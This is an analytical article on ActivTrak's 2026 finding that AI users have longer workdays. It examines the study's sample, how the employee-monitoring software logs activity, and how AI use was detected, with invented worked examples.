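# How ActivTrak's 2026 study of AI and the workday measured AI use and work time

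## The study and the workers it covered

ActivTrak, a company in Austin, Texas, sells software that records what employees do on their work computers and turns the records into reports for managers. Its research arm, the ActivTrak Productivity Lab, uses the same kind of records to publish findings about office work in general. *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, a Lab publication that ActivTrak released on 29 October 2026, examines how the use of AI tools relates to the length of the workday.

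As Gil reported in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (2026), the workdays of AI users spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, against 7.6 hours for non-users. The 90 minutes of the title are the distance from 7.6 hours to the top of the users' range; to the bottom of the range it is about 48 minutes. (A span, in ActivTrak's usual definition, runs from the first recorded activity of the day to the last, breaks included.)

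ActivTrak grouped workers by their use of AI between April and September 2026 and compared the groups' averages over those same months. The 90 minutes is therefore a difference between groups of workers, not a change in anyone's day after they took up AI.

### ActivTrak's interest in the subject

In its July 2026 release, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows*, ActivTrak reported having more than 9,500 customer organisations and named three investment firms as its backers. It sells tools for monitoring employees, checking whether staff keep to schedules and office-attendance rules, planning headcount and, since spring 2026, measuring AI use.

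The Productivity Lab is part of this business. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*, a March 2026 release from ActivTrak, describes the Lab as the company's "research and advisory division", which works with customers and consultancies to apply its findings. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the Lab and speaks for the October study, is also ActivTrak's chief customer officer.

ActivTrak's research and sales are most closely linked on AI. In its State of the Workplace report of March 2026, ActivTrak (2026) coined the term "AI Measurement Gap" for the distance between how widely organisations have adopted AI and how well they can measure its effects. Four weeks later the company had a product to address the gap, AI Insights, whose launch CMOtech US covered in *ActivTrak launches AI insights to track workplace use* (2026). On the product's sales page, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on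 Work*, ActivTrak tells managers they will see who uses AI, both in standalone tools and in tools embedded in other programs. On another page it offers to classify a customer's staff by how often they use AI. The October study does much the same for 467 companies, grading workers by their daily AI use and comparing embedded with browser-based tools, so it also serves as a demonstration of the product.

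ActivTrak's chief executive has used the Lab's data to make a sales argument. In *ActivTrak CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Farris (2026) warned of runaway AI costs and of employees whose AI workflows do not fit the wider business. Farris's answer to both was "more visibility into how AI transforms work", which is what the company sells. The reports also bring publicity. ActivTrak's press page lists coverage by TIME, Forbes, Fortune, Inc. and Bloomberg, all from March 2026, the month of the State of the Workplace report. Competitors publish research too. The time-tracking vendor Hubstaff released *AI Is Saving Employees Time, but Employers Aren't Getting the Capacity* (2026) two days before ActivTrak's October release.

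The Lab has published results in both directions on whether AI use goes with longer workdays. In March 2025, ActivTrak (2025) reported that AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer than those of other employees. In July 2026, Altemus (2026) wrote in *Productivity Lab Findings* that the workers who had built AI most deeply into their work had shorter workday spans than those who used it for single tasks, and that the data suggested "the exact opposite" of a treadmill of overwork. Three months later, Mauch said that the Lab's research showed AI contributing to longer workdays. ActivTrak sells measurement, and either result gives managers a reason to measure. A finding that AI makes no difference worth tracking would be of little use to the company. Its commercial interest therefore gives little reason to suspect the direction of the October result, but more reason to want to know how the Lab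 picked its sample and comparisons.

### How the finding reached the press

Bloomberg covered the study in a newsletter on 2 November, with a comment from Mauch, and Gil wrote about it for Gizmodo the next morning. Moore (2026) covered it for TechRadar on 4 November in *'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'*. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), published the same day, is the most detailed English-language account. The Village Україна's *Люди, які користуються ШІ на роботі, працюють до 90 хвилин довше щодня* (2026) also appeared that day and reported the finding in Ukrainian, with Gizmodo as its source.

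All these articles rely on one company's announcement, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the evidence. They also differ on details. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, published by Futurism on 8 November, applied the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users alone and called the figures "active" workdays. Gil and Tech Times UK both applied the range to AI users as a whole, and Tech Times UK pointed out that a span is not the same as active work. Their version is more plausible because a range of averages needs at least two groups.

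### The sample

The study covers 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September 2026, according to Tech Times UK. That period has 128 weekdays, including public holidays. "Knowledge workers" usually means people whose jobs involve handling information, mostly office staff, but none of the press accounts includes ActivTrak's definition. The study used telemetry, meaning records of computer activity that software collects automatically, rather than questionnaires.

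By the Lab's own standards this is a small sample.

| | State of the Workplace (March 2026) | AI maturity analysis (July 2026) | Workday analysis (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to December 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | 1 April to 25 September 2026 |
| Workers | 163,638 | 120,620 | 9,140 |
| Organisations | 1,111 | 1,009 | 467 |
| Workers per organisation | about 147 | about 120 | about 20 |
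| Stated basis of the sample | main data set, with separate subsets for some findings | the same workers through three quarters | none reported |

Between July and October the number of organisations fell by about half, while the number of workers fell by 92%, a drop that fewer customers alone cannot explain. Either the Lab included only some of the workers at each company, or the larger companies dropped out. The press accounts include no selection rule that would show which happened, and no more detailed report with a note on method has surfaced with the release.

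The sample of 9,140 may be small for an innocent reason, such as a requirement that workers have records covering a long enough period. ActivTrak set such a requirement for one finding in the Lab's March report, which needed workers with 180 days of records before they first used AI and 180 days after. Out of a data set of more than 160,000 people, 10,584 at 376 companies qualified, about 28 per company. The Lab published the requirement and both numbers in a short table.

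Without the selection rule, several quite different samples remain possible. If the Lab drew workers at random from its customers' staff, the small number is not much of a problem. If it kept only people with unbroken records for six months, it lost new hires, leavers and probably some part-timers. It may also have used only companies that bought AI Insights, where management is already watching AI use and perhaps pressing for more of it. Or it may have picked workers to get enough heavy users, who are rare, in which case the sample's mix of users and non-users would not match that of a real workforce. These possibilities are conjecture, but each sample would support a different reading of the same averages.

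### Whom the sample can represent

At most, the results describe office employees of organisations that have bought ActivTrak's software, while they work on computers that run it. The 467 companies are about 5% of the customers ActivTrak claims. Employers that pay to monitor their staff may well differ from others in how they manage hours and how hard they push new tools, but this can't be checked from the study. ActivTrak's Chrome Web Store listing offers an extension for Chrome OS and mentions versions for Windows and Mac. It is fairly safe to infer from this that work on paper, on a private phone or on an unmonitored home computer counts for little or nothing in the data.

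The press accounts describe the sample only as "knowledge workers", without giving their countries, industries or occupations. ActivTrak said in its March release that its data covered more than 23 industries, including finance, insurance, law, construction and cloud services, and companies from small firms to large enterprises. This is the closest description available, but it applies to the 1,111 organisations in the March report, and the 467 in this sample may differ.

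The mix of workers matters because ActivTrak's own figures vary widely between groups. Its March report put the average workday in 2025 at 8 hours 44 minutes, but at 9 hours 45 minutes for people who split a single day between office and home. In insurance, law and finance, 79% of employees kept close to their target for daily productive hours, compared with 43% in education. If the AI users included more split-day workers or fewer education employees than the non-users, the two groups' figures would differ even if AI had no effect.

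The accounts also don't say whether ActivTrak excluded part-time workers, and a modest number of them could change the averages considerably. In a hypothetical example, full-time staff have a span of 8.4 hours whether or not they use AI, and part-time staff have a span of 4.4 hours. If one in five non-users works part-time and none of the AI users does, the average is 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 for users. These averages match the published figure for non-users and the lower of the two published figures for users, even though AI has no effect on anyone's span in the example.

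One better source on the workforce at large is *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults and found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. That is close to the 43% of employees whom Farris counted as AI users in the July data, but the two figures are hard to compare because the survey relied on self-reports and included self-employed and gig workers, whom an employer's monitoring software would mostly miss. Lazer and colleagues also found that the time workers say AI saves them rises steeply with education, income and seniority. If ActivTrak's heavy users are also more senior than its non-users, the two groups hold different jobs, and senior jobs often come with long days. The press accounts contain nothing on seniority.

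### What ActivTrak disclosed

The published material consists of quotations from Mauch, the cut-offs for light, regular and heavy use, and averages for workday span, heavy users' extra after-hours work, application switching and focus session length. The press accounts do not match the averages of 8.4 and 9.1 hours to particular groups of users. They compare the focus sessions of heavy and light users but give no figure for non-users.

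The most basic omission is the size of the groups. ActivTrak has published such numbers before. In the July analysis, Altemus listed 32,282 workers at the first stage of AI use, 16,772 at the second and 2,369 at the third, which leaves about 57% of the sample as non-users. The March report, which counted differently, found that 80% of employees used AI tools, leaving 20% who did not. Applied to 9,140 people, those two shares would give between about 1,800 and 5,200 non-users. There could be only about 180 heavy users if they were as rare as workers at July's third stage, which ActivTrak defined differently.

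The accounts also contain no measure of how much individuals differ from their group's average, and no statistical test of whether chance could have produced the gaps. If, for example, workers' typical spans vary with a standard deviation of two hours, the average for 180 heavy users would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 minutes either way, compared with about 7 minutes for 1,000 heavy users.

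Colleagues also tend to keep similar hours, so 20 people from one company provide less information than 20 people from 20 companies. With a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues (again an assumption), the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 9,140 workers provide about as much information as 3,150 independent ones. A gap of 90 minutes would still be well above what chance could explain, but the study's smaller differences might not be, such as the 18 extra minutes of after-hours work that heavy users recorded.

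Chance is therefore a smaller concern for the headline figure than a lack of adjustment. The accounts of the study do not mention any attempt to compare AI users with non-users who had similar jobs, seniority, contracts and employers. They also do not establish whether ActivTrak compared people within the same company, so a few firms with long hours and many AI users could account for part of the gap between the groups.

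## What the monitoring software records

The study's averages come from logs that ActivTrak's software writes on employees' computers throughout the day. Press accounts don't explain how the software produces these logs, but ActivTrak's customer support pages describe the process in some detail. It is fairly safe to infer that the study's data began this way, though the Lab may have processed the records further before analysing them.

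### From the computer to the dataset

Nina, an invented analyst, has a Windows laptop on which her employer has installed ActivTrak's monitoring program. ActivTrak calls this program the agent, and it runs in the background. According to ActivTrak's *macOS 27 (Golden Gate) Deployment Guidance*, employers can tell staff about the agent, or install it silently if their policies allow monitoring without notice. The Chromebook agent shows an icon in the browser, but ActivTrak describes its other agents as hidden, so Nina may not know she has one.

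When Nina opens Word, the agent logs the program, when she opened it and how long she stays in it. According to ActivTrak, it also records other details, including her name and the computer's name, time zone and network addresses. At the basic setting, ActivTrak shows only a site's domain, so a visit to a chatbot appears under the chatbot's domain without the conversation's title. Some plans and add-ons also show window titles and full web addresses. The agent detects that Nina is typing but does not log which keys she presses, and it does not use the camera. It counts input in the front window, so if she types in Word while a video call runs on her second screen, the time presumably goes to Word.

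Each program or site also has a category: productive, unproductive or undefined. Administrators at the customer company decide which is which, and a new tool stays undefined until someone classifies it. ActivTrak advises them to concentrate on activities of more than an hour because short ones have little effect on the reports. A chatbot that staff open for a few minutes a day could therefore stay undefined for a long time. (How the study recognised AI tools is a separate matter from this sorting.)

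The agent then encrypts the entries and sends them to ActivTrak's storage on Google's cloud. According to ActivTrak, if Nina loses her connection, the agent saves the entries on the laptop and uploads them later, so offline work on the laptop still counts. Customers who export their data get a daily summary with one row per activity for each user. These daily totals would not have been enough for the October study, which required heavy users to have at least five separate AI sessions a day, so the Lab presumably worked from the individual time-stamped entries.

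### Active, passive and inactive time

The software has to decide what to do when input stops. ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time* sets out the default rules:

- **Active time** runs while the user types, clicks or moves the mouse, and for the first 2 minutes after the last input.
- **Passive time** covers the next 5 minutes without input. The software credits it to whatever program the person was using last.
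- **Inactive time** begins after 7 minutes without input. Tracking stops until the keyboard or mouse moves again.

ActivTrak's *Glossary* counts a 15-minute break differently, with 2 minutes active, 3 passive and the remaining 10 inactive. The two counts differ by 2 minutes per long pause, or 20 minutes a day for someone who takes ten. The figures below use the seven-minute version because it has the fuller worked example.

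Screen time is the sum of active and passive time. Neither is the same as work, since checking social media during a break also counts as active time. The company's closest measure of work is time in productive programs plus time in any offline meetings it can import from a calendar.

Employers can change the thresholds or let passive time run without limit. A change affects only new records, and ActivTrak warns administrators that it cannot recover or adjust old ones. Because the study pools 467 companies, the same pause can be recorded differently at different employers. The Lab could trim every company's records to the strictest rule, but it could not restore time that the agents never logged. None of the press accounts mentions such trimming.

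### Ninety minutes of an invented morning

Suppose that Nina's employer uses the default settings and has classified Word, Outlook and Zoom as productive, but not the chatbot.

| Time | What Nina does | What the software logs |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:25 | Writes a report in Word | Word, productive: 25 minutes active |
| 9:25–9:35 | Answers email in Outlook | Outlook, productive: 10 minutes active |
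| 9:35–9:50 | Pauses to discuss the report with a colleague at the next desk | Outlook, productive: 2 minutes active, 5 passive; then 8 inactive |
| 9:50–10:20 | Presents on a Zoom call for 5 minutes, then listens | Zoom, productive: 7 minutes active, 5 passive; then 18 inactive |
| 10:20–10:26 | Questions a chatbot in a browser tab | The chatbot's domain, undefined: 6 minutes active |
| 10:26–10:30 | Edits the report again | Word, productive: 4 minutes active |

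Nina worked for 90 minutes. The log shows 64 minutes of screen time, 54 active and 10 passive, and counts 58 of the 64 as productive. It records seven minutes of her conversation about the report as email and doesn't record the other eight. Most of the call is missing too. If her employer has connected its calendars and the call qualifies as a scheduled meeting, the software adds the call's 18 missing minutes, and her work time rises to 76 minutes.

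The span from first to last recorded activity is 90 minutes in all of these versions. But if Nina had stopped for the day when the call ended at 10:20, her last recorded activity would have been at 10:02, unless the calendar entry extended it. Gaps in the middle of a day therefore have little effect on the study's headline measure, while anything the software misses at either end shortens the measured day.

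### Work that leaves no record

In the software's log, thinking at a desk, reading a contract on paper and talking on the phone all look the same as leaving the room. If the employer has switched on the calendar feature, the software can add planned in-person meetings from calendar entries, but it still misses unplanned ones. It also misses email that employees answer on their own phones.

Such omissions probably affect some workers more than others, which would distort the comparison. Workers have to be at a computer to count as AI users in these data, and people who spend much of the day at one have more opportunities to use AI and leave more complete records of their hours. Suppose two employees both work from 8:30 to 17:30. One is at the computer throughout and uses a chatbot. The other begins with 45 minutes of phone calls and ends with 45 minutes in a colleague's office, neither of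 which is in the calendar. The software would record a span of 9 hours for the first and 7.5 hours for the second, although they worked equally long.

Missing records may explain part of the published gap, but how much is unknown. The sample consists of knowledge workers, most of whom presumably start and finish many of their days on a computer, so missing records are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Comparing AI users with non-users who had similar midday screen time would help show how large the effect is.

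Employers also choose the hours in which the agent collects data. ActivTrak states that new users join a default tracking schedule, which typically runs around the clock, but administrators can change it. At a company that tracks only from 8:00 to 18:00, nobody can have a recorded span of more than ten hours, and late-evening work isn't recorded. Employers can also put people on a "Do Not Track" list, which removes them from the records.

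### Time the software counts by mistake

Under the default rules, a computer left on and unattended adds at most seven minutes to recorded time, but it could add hours if the employer has removed the limit on passive time. In 2022 and 2023 ActivTrak corrected several faults that inflated recorded time on Windows machines, including some caused by lock screens, closed laptops and stray mouse movements. Version 9.0, which became generally available on 26 February 2026, fixed another fault, in which locking or unlocking a computer could appear in the log outside the schedule. One such entry late at night could lengthen a day's span by hours if the analysis did not filter it out.

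The fix came five weeks before the study period began, and most agents update automatically. But ActivTrak will accept data from versions older than 9.0 until August 2027, so some computers in the sample may still have had the fault.

A mouse jiggler is a device or program that moves the pointer so that its owner appears to be working. ActivTrak's *Release Notes* describe a safeguard against this that by default limits any single activity to 60 minutes of active time. In the company's example, a jiggler that ran for 8 hours and 22 minutes adds only one hour to the reports. Employers can set the limit anywhere from 30 to 120 minutes or turn it off. On Windows, version 9.0 also usually detects repetitive input in under ten minutes and leaves whatever follows out of the reports.

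These safeguards can also affect real work. The *Glossary* illustrates focused time with an analyst who spends two uninterrupted hours on a financial model in Excel. Taken literally, the 60-minute limit would exclude the second hour, unless switching files counts as a new activity. Some gaming mice and built-in trackpads send a constant stream of signals, and ActivTrak acknowledges that the agent may then log a session as repetitive activity while the person is working. The company attributes this to the hardware and to one type of alarm, and it is unclear whether the reports omit any working time as a result.

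### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Some employees react to monitoring by using mouse jigglers, which are common enough that ActivTrak has spent years building ways to detect them. Subtler reactions are harder to detect. An employee who knows about the software might touch the mouse during a phone call, or open the laptop early to appear to start on time.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people in total. It found practically no relation between monitoring and performance, and slightly more stress among monitored workers. This finding about performance may not apply to time at the keyboard, because a person can spend longer there without performing better.

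Everyone in ActivTrak's sample was monitored, including workers who didn't use AI. If monitoring led all of them to add ten minutes to their recorded day, both groups' averages would rise and the gap between them would stay the same. The comparison would be biased only if AI users and non-users reacted differently. That could happen at companies that both watch hours closely and press staff to use AI, where workers anxious to look good have reason to open the chatbot and stay online late. The reaction could also depend on whether workers know about the monitoring, since those at companies that installed the software silently wouldn't know to change their behavior. The press accounts don't break down the results by these company practices or by workers' awareness.

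### Telemetry compared with asking people

Despite these faults, the software records some things more reliably than people remember them. Few people could say how many times they switched programs last Tuesday, or the minute they stopped work. The agent can log both as they happen, for thousands of people over six months, without asking them anything. Measures such as application switches and focus sessions would hardly be possible without it.

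*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson, Sewall and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's reports of their use with logs from their devices. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.38. Squared, this is 0.14, so differences in logged use accounted for only about 14% of the differences in people's answers. The research dealt largely with phones and other digital media, and people may well estimate their working hours more accurately than their time spent scrolling. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer logs for measuring screen activity that happens in short bursts, including much AI use.

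Surveys can collect information that no log contains. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming publish a quarterly series based on a survey of American workers aged 18 to 64. Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. These estimates are guesses about a hypothetical week and may be poor, but monitoring software has no equivalent because it can only log what happened.

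The survey results and ActivTrak's data can also differ and both be correct. Someone who saves three hours on existing tasks but takes on five hours of new ones works two hours more that week. The survey would show the time saved on existing tasks, while ActivTrak's data would show a longer week.

The logs don't record what employees produce. "Productive" describes the program in use, so an hour in Excel counts as productive even if the spreadsheet is wrong or nobody reads it. Records of the kind the support pages describe have no field for a finished task, so they can't be the basis for Mauch's comment that AI "may help employees complete tasks faster." They also can't easily separate two of the explanations Gil offered for the longer days, that AI encourages people to take on more work and that sorting through poor AI output takes extra time. An hour spent correcting a chatbot's mistakes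 in Word produces the same entry as an hour spent writing an additional report there.

### Who can see the records

ActivTrak described the October study's source as "proprietary behavioral work data" and the data in its March report as aggregated and anonymised. The published figures are averages over many people. ActivTrak states on its privacy page that user data "can be anonymized and aggregated", but doesn't list the fields that anonymising removes. To anonymise the data, the company would have to remove names, login names, computer names and network addresses, along with any window titles or calendar entries that identify someone.

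The data must have kept some identifier while the Lab analyzed them. The Lab had to link each worker's entries across days to grade their AI use over several months, and it had to know which workers worked for the same company to count 467 companies. A random code in place of each name is enough for this. Strictly speaking, such data are pseudonymous, meaning that the names are gone but each person's records are still linked.

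ActivTrak also offers "data hashing" to customers who ask for it. This replaces window titles and the detailed part of web addresses with scrambled codes, which protects what was on the screen but doesn't hide who was using the computer.

The Lab's publications keep workers anonymous to the public, but their own managers may be able to look up the same six months by name. Managers with the right permissions can filter reports by individual employee, and customers can search the log event by event and export it as a spreadsheet. ActivTrak suggests on its support pages searching for "Logon" to find out when people signed in. In its *Glossary* for customisable reports, the example of an alarm count lists "Anthony Z." with 39 alarms and "Brady J." with 38. Customers who buy an add-on can also get screenshots.

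People outside the company cannot check the result, because ActivTrak has released no data with it. A participating employer could examine only its own staff, about 20 people on average, and only if it knew it was in the sample. The Professional plan includes 12 months of history as standard and the Essentials plans include 6, so by late September 2027 customers who have not paid for more will no longer be able to see data from the study period. Protecting employees is a good reason not to publish their logs, but ActivTrak could still publish the settings and filters it used, or let an independent researcher rerun the comparison under a confidentiality agreement.

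## How use of generative AI was detected

To compare AI users with non-users, the Productivity Lab first had to find AI use in logs of program names, web addresses and times. The usual method is to check each entry against a list of AI tools, add up the time the matching tools spent in the front window, and start a new session after a long enough gap. Vaid and Whillans (2026), researchers outside the company, used similar logs to study AI use in *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events*.

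Tech Times UK confirms that the study based its grades on daily minutes and sessions, and that it compared embedded AI (features inside a worker's main program) with browser-based AI (separate websites, such as a chatbot). The press accounts don't include the list of tools, the length of the gap that ends a session, or the rule for distinguishing the use of embedded AI from ordinary work.

ActivTrak does document some of these rules for AI Insights, a product it sells. The product and the study both use a threshold of five sessions a day, so they may well count sessions the same way. Applying any of the product's other rules to the study is an inference.

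### The list of AI tools

ActivTrak has sorted AI tools automatically since November 2023, when HRTech Cube covered the new feature in *ActivTrak introduces New Capability to Measure AI Usage Trends* (2023). ActivTrak said then that it correctly identified more than 90% of AI tools and websites. That figure is three years old and refers to tools, not minutes of use. Missing a tenth of all tools might hardly change the total, because use is so concentrated. Altemus reported in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* that employees used ChatGPT 27 times as much as the runner-up, Cursor. But anyone whose only AI tool was missing from the list would count as a non-user.

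AI Insights is stricter about what it counts. According to ActivTrak, a separate AI program or website counts toward a worker's AI use only if the employer has classified it as productive and placed it in a category that the employer has selected as AI, which by default is "AI Tools & Assistants". ActivTrak says wrong classification is the most common reason for missing AI data. Nina, the invented analyst from the previous section, spent six minutes with a chatbot that her employer had left undefined. Under these rules, that time wouldn't count, and she would be a non-user if she used no other AI tool.

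The software can still recognise such tools. Its compliance dashboard lists AI tools that the employer has marked unproductive or never classified, so the Lab could have included them, but it may not have. A switch from counting every AI tool to counting only approved ones might help explain why the share of AI users the Lab reported fell from 80% in March to 43% in July, though the two analyses also covered different workers and periods.

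It is also unclear whose list the Lab used. According to ActivTrak's release notes, AI Insights went on sale on 29 May 2026 as an early-access product for selected accounts. The study period had begun eight weeks earlier, so the Lab may have applied one list of its own to all 467 companies. That would be the better choice, because a chatbot would then count the same way at every employer.

### Minutes and sessions

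AI Insights calculates a worker's average daily AI use by dividing total AI minutes by the number of days the person was active. In ActivTrak's example, 900 minutes over 20 workdays is 45 minutes a day. Someone who used AI for 90 minutes every other workday would have the same average.

Under the default settings, the software counts up to seven minutes without input as time in the program in the foreground. If the Lab counted this passive time, a worker who asked a chatbot one question and went to get coffee would have seven minutes of AI use, and two such questions a day would be enough to move from light to regular use. That error would be large compared with most people's use, since Altemus found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools, or less than about five minutes of an eight-hour day.

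ActivTrak defines the number of sessions as the average number of times a day that a user "initiates a new AI session", but doesn't specify how long a break must be before the next visit counts as new. In one example, a woman opens Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the morning, after lunch and later in the afternoon. This counts as three sessions, as it would under almost any rule. In another example, a worker at the highest stage of AI use switches between AI tools and other applications more than five times a day. Here ActivTrak seems to count every return to the tool as a new session.

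The choice can decide who is a heavy user. Suppose that a worker has a chatbot in front at these times:

- 9:00–9:10
- 9:12–9:20
- 9:45–9:55
- 14:00–14:15
- 14:18–14:25

The total is 50 minutes, enough for the heavy group. If every return starts a new session, there are five sessions, and the worker qualifies. If a session ends only after ten minutes away, there are three, and if it ends only after 30 minutes, there are two. According to Vaid and Whillans, knowledge workers switch between applications thousands of times a day, so without a minimum gap, some people would have a very high session count for what they would call one long conversation with a chatbot.

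### Chatbots in a browser or a desktop program

A chatbot in a browser tab is the easiest kind of AI to detect, because its web domain identifies it. Time in the window is a fair measure of use, but it can be too low or too high. The log probably leaves out time when Nina reads the chatbot's answer on a second screen while typing in Word, or answers email while the chatbot works on a long request. It can also include time when the chatbot's window is in front but she is thinking about something else.

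The domain is less useful for detecting AI use when a site offers both AI and other services. For example, an AI-written answer at the top of a Google results page is generative AI by any ordinary definition, but at the basic setting the log contains only Google's domain.

ActivTrak can match desktop AI programs, such as the ChatGPT app, by program name, and they raise the same questions about window time. AI Insights groups them with chatbot websites as "standalone" tools, but the study's published comparison is between embedded and browser-based AI. The accounts of that comparison don't mention desktop programs, so their users could be in either group or in neither.

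### AI inside an office suite or a code editor

A program's name is no longer enough to detect AI use when the AI is embedded in the program. Monitoring software records an entry for Google Docs whether a person writes a letter there or has Google's Gemini write it. To tell the two apart, the software must detect some sign of the AI feature itself, such as the opening of its side panel.

ActivTrak began measuring the use of Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Google Workspace only after the study period. In May 2026, ActivTrak (2026) still listed this measurement as "coming soon" in a version of AI Insights for outside reporting tools. The feature went live on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), a repost of the company's announcements. That was seven weeks after the study's data ended and two weeks after ActivTrak published the results. According to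 the announcement, a team drafting with Gemini in Google Docs "didn't show up as AI users before".

Even now, the detection works only with a new version of the Windows agent and an extension in each browser, and it covers only websites on a list that ActivTrak maintains. It does not support Macs yet. ActivTrak does not mention these limits on the product's sales page, where it says that AI Insights measures embedded AI such as Copilot in Word.

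Yet the October study reported results for embedded AI, so the Lab must have had some way of finding it. It may have tested the new detection early on a few customers' computers. It may have used window titles or full web addresses, where customers collected them. More simply, it may have counted whole programs. Altemus included Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, among AI assistants. If the Lab matched Cursor by name, it counted every minute in the program as AI use, including time a programmer spent typing code by hand or reading a colleague's code.

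The study may have counted all time in code editors with built-in AI, such as Cursor, as AI use. This is conjecture, but it would fit the low rate of application switching among users of embedded AI, since programmers can stay in their editor for hours. It would also change how to interpret the results. A programmer who spent four hours a day in Cursor would have 240 minutes of AI use however little the AI did, so the heavy group would include many programmers. The group's longer workdays might then be due to occupation.

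If the Lab had no method for detecting AI use in office suites, it would have counted people who used AI only through Word or Google Docs as non-users, even if they used it all day. There could be many such people, since employers often buy Copilot or Gemini along with the office programs their staff already have.

AI Insights currently classifies a tool as standalone or embedded depending on the employer's settings. ActivTrak gives the example of ChatGPT, whose use counts as embedded if the employer hasn't selected a category containing it. If the Lab adopted this rule from a test version, the embedded group could include people who used a chatbot in a browser tab.

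### Agents that work in the background

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. When a worker uses one, time in the AI window has almost no relation to time using AI. A worker might spend two minutes telling an agent to reconcile a set of accounts, then turn to email while it works for three hours. The log would record two minutes of AI use. If the agent runs in a command-line window, as many coding agents do, the log may not include an AI program.

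AI Insights doesn't yet measure work delegated to agents. ActivTrak's model of AI adoption has two upper stages for people who manage agents, but ActivTrak describes both as planned. Measuring use by minutes in an AI tool's window could therefore class someone who delegates half a job to agents as a light user, below a colleague who chats with a bot for an hour.

An AI provider's billing records would detect AI use better, because they include work done by a model whether or not anyone has its window open. Farris recounted how ActivTrak's operations team noticed rising bills from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked into the data, and found employees using the most powerful model to rewrite customer emails. Nothing in the accounts of the study suggests that the Lab had billing records of this kind.

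An agent that controls the screen raises the reverse problem, because its clicks might look like the worker's own. ActivTrak's safeguards target repetitive input, and an agent's input may not be repetitive. If the software logs this input as activity, an agent left running into the evening would lengthen the worker's recorded day. How often this happened between April and September is unknown.

### AI use that the logs miss

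The logs don't include AI use, or any other work, on private phones and unmonitored home computers. Staff have a particular reason to use AI on these devices when their employer forbids or blocks AI tools.

Hale (2026) reported in July on the spread of unapproved use in *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*. ActivTrak probably missed a much smaller share of workers than the one in Hale's headline. Many people use unapproved tools on their work computers, where the agent can log them, and some also use an approved tool, which makes them AI users anyway. A worker would be wrongly classed as a non-user only if all of their AI use was either invisible to the Lab or excluded from its count.

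Surveys provide another rough check. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll, which Hubstaff commissioned, of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. In it, 79% said they used AI for work, while ActivTrak's July analysis had recorded AI use for 43%. If both figures were right for the same workforce, 36 of every 57 recorded non-users, or 63%, would actually be AI users. That is close to a worst case, because the poll and the logs cover different people, and someone who tried a chatbot once last year may say yes in a poll. ActivTrak's March figure, which also came from logs, was 80%, one percentage point above the poll's.

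### AI use that the logs overstate

A chatbot open in a background tab adds nothing to measured AI use. One left in front on an unattended computer usually stops being counted after seven minutes, like any other program.

Personal queries are harder to exclude. From December 2026, ActivTrak plans to let customers collect what employees type into AI tools, sort it by type of work and label private use "Non-Business", with reports to follow in 2027. If a customer hasn't switched this on for a tool, the software records only how long the tool was in use, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement. The study's data are older than the feature, so an employee planning a holiday with ChatGPT would look the same as one drafting a contract. Planning the holiday at 19:00 on a work laptop might also extend the recorded workday, though personal browsing can do this for employees who don't use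 AI too.

Some employees also use AI for show. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reported on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a technology company. It found that 52% said they used AI more often than necessary in order to meet their organisation's expectations, and 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work. Hale (2026), in *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses*, attributed such pretence to fear. Falsely telling a manager that one uses AI doesn't affect telemetry, but typing into a chatbot for show does. Telemetry correctly counts that time as use of the tool, but the time is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to the work.

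### How hidden use changes the gap

Errors in detection put people in the wrong group, and the effect on the measured gap can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose that true non-users have an average workday span of 460 minutes and AI users one of 520, so the true gap is 60 minutes. One in five recorded non-users secretly uses AI and has the same hours as other AI users. The average for recorded non-users is then

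0.8 × 460 + 0.2 × 520 = 472 minutes,

and the measured gap is 520 − 472 = 48 minutes. In general, if a share *h* of recorded non-users are hidden users, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − *h*).

People wrongly recorded as AI users also shrink the gap. If they make up a share *f* of recorded AI users and work the same hours as non-users, the factor becomes (1 − *h* − *f*). If *f* is one tenth and *h* is still one fifth, the 60-minute gap shrinks to 42 minutes.

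We can be sure that poor detection makes the published gap smaller than the real one only if the hidden users resemble the visible ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. An employer might give AI licences to full-time staff first, while part-timers use AI on their own phones. Or the hidden users might be overloaded staff who use a forbidden tool to keep up. The table compares these cases for 100 visible users and 100 recorded non-users, 20 of whom are hidden users. The true gap is the average for all 120 AI users minus the average for the 80 true non-users.

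| Hidden users' average span | Recorded non-users' average | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 minutes, like visible users | 472 minutes | 48 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 430 minutes, shorter than anyone else's | 454 minutes | 66 minutes | 45 minutes |
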